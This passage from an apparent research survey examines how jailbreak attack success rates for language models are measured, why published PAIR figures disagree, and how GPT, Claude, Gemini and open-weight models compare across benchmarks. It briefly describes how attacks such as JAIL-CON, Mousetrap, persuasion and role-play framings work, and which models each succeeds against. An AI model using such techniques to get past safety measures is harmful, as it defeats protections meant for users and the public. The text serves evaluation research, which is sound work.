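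However, the labelers only saw answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, and left many answers that a similar judge had already misclassified. The result is good evidence that judges struggle with these difficult answers, but it doesn't show that they do no better than chance on everything an attack produces. Using several judges may not solve the problem, because on some goals almost all of them agreed and were wrong.

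The language model that applies a rubric also affects the result. Davis and colleagues ran PAIR against Qwen2-7B with three small judge models and three judging methods. In one method, their own semantic reconstruction game, a model infers the request from the answer alone, then compares it with the original goal and several similar decoys. The answer counts as a jailbreak if the inferred request matches the goal in most comparisons.

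| Judging method | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 8% | 68% | 84% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 92% | 26% | 88% |
| Reconstruction game | 86% | 64% | 82% |

Each column is a separate run of PAIR because the judge model also guided the search, so differences across a row reflect changes in both the jailbreak prompts and the verdicts. Within a column, only the scoring method changes. With Qwen as the judge, replacing a yes-or-no question with the StrongREJECT rubric raised PAIR's ASR from 8% to 92%.

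These small models often misapplied the rubric. On a separate set of human-labeled refusals, which should have scored zero, they gave average scores of about 0.3. In Souly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini gave completely harmless answers an average of 0.039 with the same rubric. A published validation of StrongREJECT is therefore weak evidence of how well it works with a different judge model. The reconstruction game was more consistent and had fewer false positives on refusals, but it missed many real jailbreaks, especially when the answer didn't contain enough information to identify the request.

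### How judge errors change an ASR

A simple formula connects a judge's error rates to the ASR it produces. Let *a* be the true success rate when each goal gets one answer. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. Real successes make up a fraction *a* of the answers and contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *a* and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). The expected ASR is the sum:

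$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose that both have a true success rate of 50%. On the first model's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16:

$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 46\%$$

On the second model's answers, the rates are 0.9 and 0.3:

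$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 60\%$$

The judge is 80% accurate on both models, but it makes the second look 14 points more vulnerable. Reporting the judge's accuracy, even separately for each model, wouldn't reveal the problem.

Real judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Errors can also vary by attack. An attack that uses meaningless strings may cause more confused answers, and a judge may mistake some of them for jailbreaks.

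The direction of the error also depends on the true success rate. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 gives a score of 30% to an attack that never works and 90% to one that always works. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a judge overstates success when the true rate is below 75% and understates it above that. The judge also shrinks the difference between any two attacks' success rates to 60% of its true size.

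### Correcting the ASR, and when it fails

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for *a* gives a corrected rate:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the second model in the example, this recovers the true rate:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 50\%$$

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction: they multiply the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but can't recover successes the judge missed. In Gao's data, it lowers the HarmBench classifier's figure from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, but leaves Qwen2.5-7B's at about 8%.

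A judge's precision also changes with the attack's true success rate, so precision measured on one attack may not apply to another. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 has a precision of 75% when half the answers are real successes, but only 25% when a tenth are.

The full correction works only if the judge can tell successes from failures. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the ASR is the same whatever the true rate is, and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, the formula magnifies small errors, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. For example, with a TPR of 0.35 and an FPR of 0.25, a one-percentage-point error in the ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

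Researchers also have to estimate the error rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. If there are *n* answers in the test, and people have labeled $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ failures to check the judge, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n} + (1-\hat{a})^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat{a}^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

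Suppose the 60% in the example came from 100 answers, and the error rates came from 50 labeled successes and 50 labeled failures. The 95% interval around the corrected rate of 50% is then about 30% to 70%. The interval around the uncorrected ASR is narrower, about 50% to 69%, but it is centered on the wrong value. The formula also shows that labeling more failures helps most when the true rate is low, because errors in the estimated FPR then have the largest effect.

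With very few labels, the correction can produce an impossible rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to a test of AI recommendation systems. One dataset had only three labels for estimating the judge's error rate on one kind of item, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The judge's error rates must also be measured on answers like the ones in the test. The share of successes can differ, because the TPR is measured only on successes and the FPR only on failures. But if a new attack or target model produces failures that are harder to recognize, the old FPR will be too low and the corrected ASR will still be too high. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each target and attack.

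Finally, the formula assumes one answer per goal. When an attack gets many tries, the judge also gets many chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge with a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent and the target gives 50 harmless answers to a goal, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

An attack that never works could therefore appear to succeed on about 40% of goals. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correcting for precision and the lowest afterward. That correction may be too harsh when several answers to the same goal pass the judge, since only one of them has to be a real success. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of the problem of false successes in their own Best-of-N tests by reviewing apparent successes by hand. For a best-of-K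 rate, a researcher needs to know how often the whole procedure wrongly counts a goal as a success, which requires human labels for the answers it selects.

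## Why do published rates for the same attack on the same model disagree?

Published evaluations of the same attack often differ in goals, judge, budget and attacker model all at once, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. PAIR is a good case to examine because many later papers use it as a baseline. Its published rates below range from 20.0% to 64% on GPT-4 and from 2% to 78.5% on GPT-4o.

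### Eight figures for PAIR

Chao and colleagues published two PAIR figures for GPT-4, one from their 2023 experiments and one from 2024. Fang and colleagues list the 2023 figure, 62%, and add one from their own rerun. Li and colleagues used PAIR as a baseline for DeepInception on both models. He and colleagues ran PAIR on GPT-4o in *Fair ASR*. He and Li (2026) did the same in *For Research Purpose Only*, which introduces a rival attack called JARC.

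| Figure | Source | Model version | Goals | Attacker model | Most target calls | Judge | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | Chao and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 50 from AdvBench | Vicuna-13B | 60 | GPT-4, score of 10 out of 10 | Share of goals |
| 48% | Chao and colleagues, 2024 | gpt-4-0125-preview | 100 from JailbreakBench | Mixtral | 90 | Llama Guard | Share of goals |
| 64% | Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | AdvBench | Matched to the original | Matched to the original | GPT-4 | Share of goals |
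| 20.0% | Li and colleagues | gpt-4-0613 | 50 from AdvBench | As in PAIR's public code | As in PAIR's public code | GPT-4, scores from 1 to 5 | Average score |
| 78.5% | He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 200 from HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | Llama Guard 4 | Share of goals |
| 34.0% | Li and colleagues | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 50 from AdvBench | As in PAIR's public code | As in PAIR's public code | GPT-4, scores from 1 to 5 | Average score |
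| 2% | He and Li | GPT-4o | 50 from AdvBench | PAIR's default | 15 | GPT-4 or Llama Guard 3, with the same result | Share of goals |
| 65% | He and Li | GPT-4o | 80 from HarmBench | PAIR's default | 15 | HarmBench classifier | Share of goals |

The current version of the PAIR paper reports 62% in an appendix and 48% in its main results, so either figure is a correct citation for "PAIR on GPT-4". Fang and colleagues' stated rule was to use each paper's primary results table, which would have given 48%, but they also preferred results on AdvBench.

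GCG's reported query count also changed between versions, from 256,000 in the 2023 paper to 5,120 in the 2024 appendix, which repeats the same GCG success rates. The new count is exactly the old one divided by the 50 goals, which may be how it arose. But the 2023 paper describes a separate search for each goal, so dividing by 50 would greatly understate the number of queries GCG used.

### Why 62% became 48%

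Part of this gap could be due to chance. With 50 goals in one test and 100 in the other, the 95% interval for the 14-point difference runs from about −3 to 31 points.

The change of model is the best-supported explanation. The 2024 target, gpt-4-0125-preview, is a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, not the original GPT-4. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, PAIR scored 16 points lower on GPT-4 Turbo than on GPT-4, slightly more than the drop in the PAIR paper. Chao and colleagues also noted in 2023 that updates to the GPT models had already lowered attack success rates.

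The judge probably mattered too. The GPT-4 judge received the goal and gave a 10 only to an answer that fully carried it out. Llama Guard received the attack prompt, the answer and a list of seven categories of unsafe content, but not the goal. It could therefore count an unsafe answer to some other request as a success, or miss a real success that fit none of its categories. It also missed far more real jailbreaks than GPT-4 in Chao and colleagues' test, so the switch probably lowered PAIR's rate.

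The larger number of streams should have raised the rate, and Mixtral may have too. No experiment in the paper changes only one of these factors between the two GPT-4 results, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 14-point difference.

### What PAIR's 20.0% means

The 20.0% on GPT-4 is the lowest possible harmfulness score, so if the judge scored all 50 answers, PAIR had no successes. Converting the score to a success rate would then widen the disagreement, from 62% versus 20% to 62% versus 0%.

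Chance can't explain a gap that large, because the 95% confidence interval for 0 successes in 50 is 0% to 7%. The different rating scales probably don't explain it either, because both judges were versions of GPT-4 and both scales reserved the top score for an answer that fully carried out the request.

Li and colleagues' results on Vicuna suggest a problem with how they ran or scored PAIR. Its score was 49.2%, so at most 18 of the 50 answers (36%) can have received a 5, while Chao and colleagues reported 100% on the same number of AdvBench goals. Li and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna instead of the 13-billion one, but a smaller model from the same family is unlikely to be that much harder to jailbreak. Their PAIR results also look erratic, since adding a defense to Falcon raised PAIR's score from 26.0% to 37.2%.

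The paper by Li and colleagues doesn't give enough detail to determine the exact cause. It refers to the methods' public code for the baselines, but PAIR's default attacker model and number of streams changed between the two versions of the PAIR paper, so that reference doesn't identify the settings. Li and colleagues also used the targets' default temperature, while Chao and colleagues used 0. If Li and colleagues found a prompt and then scored a new answer to it, some successes could have disappeared, though probably not all.

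The 34.0% on GPT-4o has the same problem with units. It equals 85 points out of 250, only 35 above the minimum of 50, so at most eight answers (16%) can have received a 5. There is also some doubt about which system produced those answers. The main text names a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, but an appendix describes using OpenAI's web interface for GPT-4o. Chao and colleagues warn that a web interface and the API can give different outputs because of settings users can't see.

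### Can the budget explain 78.5% and 2%?

He and colleagues allowed PAIR 100 target calls on GPT-4o, while He and Li allowed 15 (three streams of five rounds each). This difference in budget can't fully explain why the published rates disagree, given the average number of calls in *Fair ASR*.

PAIR averaged 29.2 calls per goal in that test. It failed on 21.5% of the goals after using all 100 calls, which contributes 21.5 to the average. The successes contribute the remaining 7.7. Let *q* be the share of all goals that PAIR first solved after call 15. Each of those took at least 16 calls, and each earlier success took at least one, so

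$$16q + (0.785 - q) \le 7.7, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q \le 0.461$$

Even in the most extreme case, then, PAIR had succeeded on at least 78.5 − 46.1 ≈ 32% of the goals by call 15. Stopping the same search there would have left a rate of 32% or more, not 2%. (He and Li also split their calls among three streams, but Chao and colleagues found that short streams work well, so this probably didn't hurt PAIR much.)

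PAIR's success rate also varied within He and Li's own results, from 2% on AdvBench to 65% on HarmBench, with the same target and the same limit of 15 calls. The goals and the final judge both changed, so either could explain the difference. GPT-4 and Llama Guard 3 both gave 2% on AdvBench, so that result doesn't depend on one unusually strict judge. The HarmBench classifier could have been too lenient, but HarmBench's validation set also covers different kinds of request, including requests for copyrighted text, and it may be easier to get a model to fulfil some of them.

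PAIR used about 63,000 tokens per goal on AdvBench and 25,000 on HarmBench, counting the attacker model, the target and the judge. It stops when its judge marks an answer as a success, so it probably stopped much earlier on HarmBench. The HarmBench goals may have been easier, or the judge may have marked failed attempts as successes. Scoring both sets of answers with all three judges would show how much of the gap in success rates comes from the choice of judge.

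The choice of test also changes how much better the new attack, JARC, looks than PAIR. On GPT-4o, JARC scored 78% on AdvBench under the GPT-4 judge and 83% on HarmBench, but its lead over PAIR was 76 points on AdvBench and only 18 on HarmBench.

Two figures can also agree by accident. He and Li summarize PAIR's performance on GPT-4o as an average ASR of 33.5%, almost the same as Li and colleagues' 34.0%. The 33.5% is a weighted average, with half the weight on the HarmBench result and a quarter on each of the two AdvBench results. The 34.0% is an average harmfulness score. Neither figure is PAIR's success rate on a single set of goals, and their similarity isn't evidence that either is right.

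### How a harmfulness score became a success rate

Fang and colleagues' table of reproduced attacks lists a published ASR of 41.6% for DeepInception on GPT-4, next to a reproduced ASR of 42.0%. But the 41.6% is the average harmfulness score from the DeepInception paper, not the share of goals on which the attack succeeded.

The 42.0% could be an average score or a pass rate. Fang and colleagues write that they follow each paper's own success criterion, so they may have calculated another average score. With 50 goals, 41.6% is 104 points out of 250 and 42.0% is 105, so the two results would differ by only one point. But the DeepInception paper doesn't define a success, and Fang and colleagues' software is written for a judge that returns a pass or a fail, so the 42.0% could instead be 21 passes out of 50.

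On the second reading, whether the rates match depends on which scores counted as a pass. At most 36% of the original answers can have scored 4 or higher, so a true rate of 42% would be higher than the original rate unless answers scored 3 also passed. Either way, the reported difference of 0.4 points would be between two different quantities.

Fang and colleagues seem to have copied the attack correctly. In a manual check, they found that their version kept the original prompts word for word, apart from two grammar corrections, and used the same defaults, and they gave it 16 out of 16 for fidelity. Such a check shows that the software runs the right attack, but not that the published number is a success rate.

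ReNeLLM may be a milder case. Its published success rate on GPT-4 is 58.9%, but Fang and colleagues' reproduction scored 72.4%. The published rate is for transfer, as Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts they had found by attacking Claude 2. If the reproduction searched for prompts directly on GPT-4, a higher rate would be expected.

Once a score appears in a column headed "ASR", other researchers can copy it without reading the original paper. Someone could then cite 41.6% for DeepInception and 62% for PAIR as if each were the percentage of goals on which the attack succeeded.

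### Are baselines deliberately weak?

A paper that introduces a new attack looks better when older attacks score badly, so its authors have little reason to spend weeks improving a baseline. Even when acting in good faith, they will usually have tried many versions of their own attack but may run the baseline only once, with default settings that somebody else chose for other models.

Papers promoting a new attack have an incentive to report weak results for competing ones, but they don't always do so. For PAIR on GPT-4, Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60% and Liu and colleagues 63.3%, both close to the original 62%, even though both papers were promoting competing attacks. Ding and colleagues measured 33.3%, and Li and colleagues' score implies 0%.

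He and Li reasonably gave PAIR fewer calls to bring its token use closer to that of the other attacks. Even with 15 calls, PAIR used about six times as many tokens per AdvBench goal on GPT-4o as JARC did. He and Li also reran PAIR on some models with 30 streams of three rounds and report that JARC stayed ahead, which is a useful check on the ranking. But a reader who copies PAIR's 2% from the main table without noting the call budget will badly understate what PAIR can do.

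Fang and colleagues' work is the best evidence that fair baselines are practical. Across 30 attacks, their reproduced success rates were an average of 5.7 points above or below the published ones. They also rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. GTA lost 48.6 points without the code, while EquaCode, which is mostly a template, lost 5.3. Researchers who reproduce an attack in good faith can therefore still get a weak baseline if the attack's description is incomplete.

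Papers can also describe a method wrongly. The 2024 PAIR paper lists the refusal phrases for its keyword judge, but the caption states the rule backwards, so an answer containing "I'm sorry" would count as jailbroken. A reader would probably notice that mistake, but would be less likely to guess that the list includes "creativity" and "awesome coffee", which are necessary to reproduce the judge exactly.

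Researchers who have an attack's code can still fail to reproduce its published success rate. Fang and colleagues' version of an attack called ISA succeeded 56% of the time, compared with a published 72%, although its main logic matched the original code. They suspect that details such as message formatting and the limit on answer length caused the difference.

The reproduction procedure also favors high rates. A reproduction that fell more than ten points short of the published figure got an extra round of debugging, but one that came out too high did not. This makes the average agreement look somewhat better than it would under an even-handed procedure. The bias is sensible for baselines, though, because people usually worry that the older attack was run too weakly.

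### Deciding whether two rates can be compared

A reader can check most pairs of published rates in five steps:

1. **Find the original number.** Open the version of the paper that the citation refers to, and check whether the number is a share of goals, an average score or a mixture of several tests.
2. **List the conditions side by side.** These are the model version, goals, attacker model, call limit and judge, plus whether the prompts came from attacking this model or another one.
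3. **Look for evidence about each difference.** A test that changed only that condition can show how large its effect might be. Without one, the difference is only a possible explanation.
4. **Calculate the margin of error.** With 50 or 100 goals, gaps of ten points or more can be chance.
5. **Check the baseline on an easy target.** If an attack fails on a model where other researchers found that it nearly always works, its low score on a harder model says little about that model.

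PAIR's 62% and 64% on GPT-4 pass this check because the second experiment was designed to match the first and the results differ by about one goal in 50. The 62% and 48% can't be compared directly because they describe different models under different judges. The 20.0% fails at the first step, while the 78.5% and 2% fail at the second, and the evidence about budgets rules out the simplest explanation for the gap between them.

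A paper can make this work much easier by reporting:

- the dated model version, the dates of the test, and whether the researchers used the API or a website
- the system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length
- the exact list of goals
- the attacker model, number of streams, rounds per stream and stopping rule for every attack, including the baselines
- how much tuning each attack received, and on which goals
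- the version and full instructions of every judge, the text it receives, the threshold for success, and its error rates against human labels
- the result for each goal after each target call, with the answers available to other researchers under suitable restrictions

The last item is the most useful because it lets others recalculate the rate at a smaller budget or apply a different judge without attacking the model again. This matters most for closed models, since the tested version may no longer be available.

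## How do GPT, Gemini, Claude and open-weight models compare under the same test?

Fang and colleagues describe attack success rate as a function of the dataset, model, judge and protocol. A comparison of models therefore has to hold the dataset, judge and protocol fixed. In tests that do this, Claude and GPT models have usually been harder to jailbreak than Gemini models, and Claude has often been the hardest. Open-weight models have ranked anywhere from first to last. The size of the gaps depends heavily on which attacks a test includes and whether it measures a model alone or a product with added filters.

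### GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro in 2024

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) reports one of the first direct comparisons of GPT and Gemini. The test used 390 questions across 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits. Takemoto compared PAIR with a simpler attack, in which the target model repeatedly rewrites the request in milder language. Both could try up to 25 prompts per question. A third attack used 24 existing jailbreak prompts from online communities. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer addressed the question directly.

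Takemoto also sent each plain question 25 times and counted it as a success if any answer passed, so the baseline had about as many tries as the attacks.

| Target | Plain question | Ready-made prompts | PAIR | Takemoto's rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 51.3% | 72.8% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 46.9% | 35.4% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemini-Pro | 55.9% | 45.6% | 84.1% | 83.3% |

PAIR's success rates on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro are almost identical, but Gemini-Pro answered more of the questions without any attack, so PAIR added 38 points on GPT-4 and 28 on Gemini-Pro. The ready-made prompts had a 45.6% success rate on Gemini-Pro, ten points lower than repeating the plain question.

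The baseline also shows which questions tested the safeguards. Both models answered every plain question about political lobbying, so no attack could raise the rate there. On malware, Gemini-Pro answered 6.7% of the plain questions and 70.0% of PAIR's versions. An overall average combines both kinds of question.

The GPT-4 results are probably less precise than the others. Every GPT-4 figure in the breakdown by scenario is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that Takemoto used ten questions per scenario for GPT-4 instead of 30. Small differences between GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro are therefore unreliable. Chao and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two when they used requests that models rarely answer without a jailbreak.

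*LJ-Bench* (2026), a set of requests based on US criminal law, produced similar results for older GPT and Gemini models. It reports that PAIR was the most effective of its attacks and plain requests the least, and that four judges agreed on this.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, subtracts the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests from the rate under attack and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. Across all models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was negative for three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, so the attacks on average lowered their unsafe rate. Chu and colleagues' attacks had the same effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

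Readers need a model's rate of unsafe answers on both plain requests and attacks, because ranking models only by the gap between the two can mislead as badly as ranking them without a baseline. A model that gives unsafe answers to 30% of plain requests and 25% of attacks has a gap of −5 points, which looks better than the 3-point gap of a model that goes from 0% to 3%.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

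Fang and colleagues built the broadest of these comparisons by attack. Their system, Jailbreak Foundry, uses language models to turn published papers into attacks that all run in one harness:

1. A planner model reads the paper, along with its public code if there is any, and writes a detailed specification.
2. A coder model writes the attack to fit a shared library and checks that it runs.
3. An auditor model compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends back any deviation for repair.
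4. The system runs the attack under the original paper's conditions and compares the two success rates.

The team rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, 22 with the help of existing code and eight from the paper alone. The new success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. One attack came out 20 points above its published rate and another 16 below. The average difference regardless of direction was 5.7 points, which better indicates how far off a single reproduction may be.

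Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench goals and GPT-4o as the judge. They tested five GPT models, two Claude models and three open-weight models from other developers, but no Gemini model. The attacks had an average success rate of 78.8% on GPT-3.5, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 71.4% on the open-weight Qwen3-14B. They succeeded much less often on two newer OpenAI models, averaging 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

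These averages hide large differences between attacks. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded, including DeepInception and TAP, but two versions of JAIL-CON, which interleaves a harmful request with a harmless one, succeeded on 94% and 90% of goals. On gpt-oss-120b, half the attacks never succeeded, but Mousetrap, which has the model undo a series of text transformations, reached 82%. The model's 9.1% average therefore understates the risk from an attacker who knows about Mousetrap. He et al. reached 97% on the same model with ReNeLLM, but they used different goals and a different judge.

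Claude has a similar weakness. The Mousetrap attack, reproduced on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with JailbreakBench goals, succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with a published rate of 87.0%.

Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by search method and carrier. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's answers succeeded more often than attacks that draw independent variants (71.5% against 45.0%). On GPT-5.1, the attacks that draw independent variants succeeded more often (50.9% against 26.8%). Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps less when a model's refusals reveal little about how to get past them.

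There is a simpler explanation for GPT-5.1, though. Only five attacks in the suite draw independent variants, and two of them are the versions of JAIL-CON. Without those two, the average of the other three is

$$\frac{5 \times 50.9 - 94 - 90}{3} \approx 23.5\%$$

which is slightly below the 26.8% for attacks that use feedback. The reversal on GPT-5.1 therefore depends on one unusually effective idea. The same caution applies to the finding that GPT-5.1 is especially weak against formal wrappers such as code and queries (65.2%), since that class has just three attacks. The contrast with gpt-oss-120b, at 2.1% on the same three, is still striking.

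The suite may also be harder on some models than on others. For 29 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues set out to reproduce a success rate published for a GPT model, most often GPT-4o, so those attacks had already worked on that family. GPT-5.1's lower average probably reflects better safeguards, but most of the attacks predate it, and a model also benefits when its developer has had time to study the attacks.

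Each attack was run with the budget from its own paper. PAIR, for example, used far more tokens per goal than ReNeLLM. This difference in budget matters less when comparing two models under one attack than two attacks on one model.

### All four groups in one test

*PandaGuard* (2025) tested 49 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and many open-weight ones. Shen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B wherever an attack needed a helper model, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge scored the answer 10 out of 10. In the table, the "all attacks" column shows results with no added defense. The other columns are averages over ten setups, nine with a defense and one without.

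| Target | All attacks, no defense | Plain request | PAIR | DeepInception | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 3.0% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.8% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 10.2% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 2% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.1% | 2% | 16% | 30% | 22% |

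The Claude and GPT models did best, Gemini came next and the open-weight models did worst. The newer model in a family wasn't always safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Qwen3 models generally did worse than Qwen2.5 models.

A shared test can support a ranking of models under its own attacks, but the percentages don't carry over to another test. GPT-4o averaged 3.0% here and 74.5% in Jailbreak Foundry. The two tests used different attacks, and the 2025 suite includes many old templates. A small attacker model and a demanding judge would also lower the rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.3% here, while Mousetrap reported 87.5% for the same model using an attack that isn't in the suite.

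### More recent models

*aiXamine* (2026) compares newer models under PAIR and two kinds of static attack, which use fixed prompts. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Target | PAIR | Jailbroken templates | Ciphers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 88.0 | 99.8 | 88.0 | 91.9 |
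| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 90.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 78.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.0 | 99.1 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 84.2 | 64.9 | 51.4 |

Among the commercial models, the order is again Claude, GPT and Gemini. The templates' success rates differ little across the newer models, and nearly all of the difference between these models comes from PAIR. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 3 have almost equal averages, but PAIR worked much better on Gemini 3 and ciphers worked much better on Claude 3.5.

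Surprisingly, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 scored higher than Claude 4.5, even though its predecessors were among the weakest models in Shen and colleagues' test. So publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model answer more jailbreak prompts. But publishing them does give attackers other options, such as fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, which none of these tests measures.

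Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is the most detailed study of recent systems. It compares three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests. It tested each model with TAP and with PAP, a persuasion attack that made one attempt per request, with no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

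| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The newest model did worst. Franco argues that Fable 5's advantage under TAP is mostly a matter of replying less often, since the three models are fairly close once empty replies are left out. Under PAP the differences remain, so Franco treats resistance to persuasion as the real distinction between them. (Persuasion was a weak point for Google too: in *LJ-Bench*, PAP was nearly as effective as PAIR on every Gemini model.)

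The adjusted TAP figures don't compare the models on the same prompts, because Fable 5 answered a smaller and probably milder selection than Opus 4.8 did. An attacker who gets an empty reply has failed, whatever the reason. The unadjusted rates, together with a test of how often each model refuses harmless requests, are therefore more relevant to someone deciding which model is safer to deploy.

The attacker model also changed between the first two targets and Fable 5.1, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. This change is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because Fable 5.1 became more resistant to TAP on child-safety requests, where the success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are required. If two are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse. Fable 5 did best under every voting rule.

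The models also failed on different subjects. On requests about phishing and ransomware, the combined rate for TAP and PAP was 26.7% on Opus 4.8 and close to zero on both Fable models. On psychological manipulation, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. The study doesn't show how Claude compares with its rivals, because it used the recent OpenAI and Google models, GPT-6 Astra Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, only as judges.

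### What does it cost to find a reliable jailbreak?

The July 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard* from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counts a prompt design as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

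The team collected 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, text encodings and false claims of authority, and combined them in two ways. A program assembled 1,000 designs at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Testing every design on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so each one went through three rounds:

1. It faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half.
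2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining designs faced all 72 requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 75%.

| Target | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random designs | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert designs | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
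| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost of finding a working design depends on how rare such designs are, because the attacker pays for the model's answers in each test. If 63 of 1,000 random designs work on Grok 4.5, an attacker needs to test about 16 on average to find one, compared with about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published estimate also corrects for redundant designs.

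For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, there is only a lower bound on the dollar cost. None of the 1,000 designs worked, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate under the Wilson formula. As many as one random design in 260 could still work. The dollar bound rests on similar statistical reasoning, so it would rise if FAR.AI tested more designs without success, even if the models hadn't changed.

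Unlike an ASR, the cost measures how hard it is to find an attack that achieves most of the goals. A design that works on 70% of requests doesn't count in the table, even though it would be useful to an attacker. The cost also depends on API prices, so if Google halved the price of Gemini, the estimate would fall by about half with no change in Gemini's safeguards.

The judge makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. In a check against 600 human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. If those error rates applied evenly, a design would need a true success rate of

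$$\frac{0.75 - 0.023}{0.764 - 0.023} \approx 98\%$$

to have an expected score of 75%. The hundreds of designs that passed on Grok suggest that the judge missed fewer of the clearest jailbreaks, but the counts are probably still too low. FAR.AI argues that this doesn't change the order of the models.

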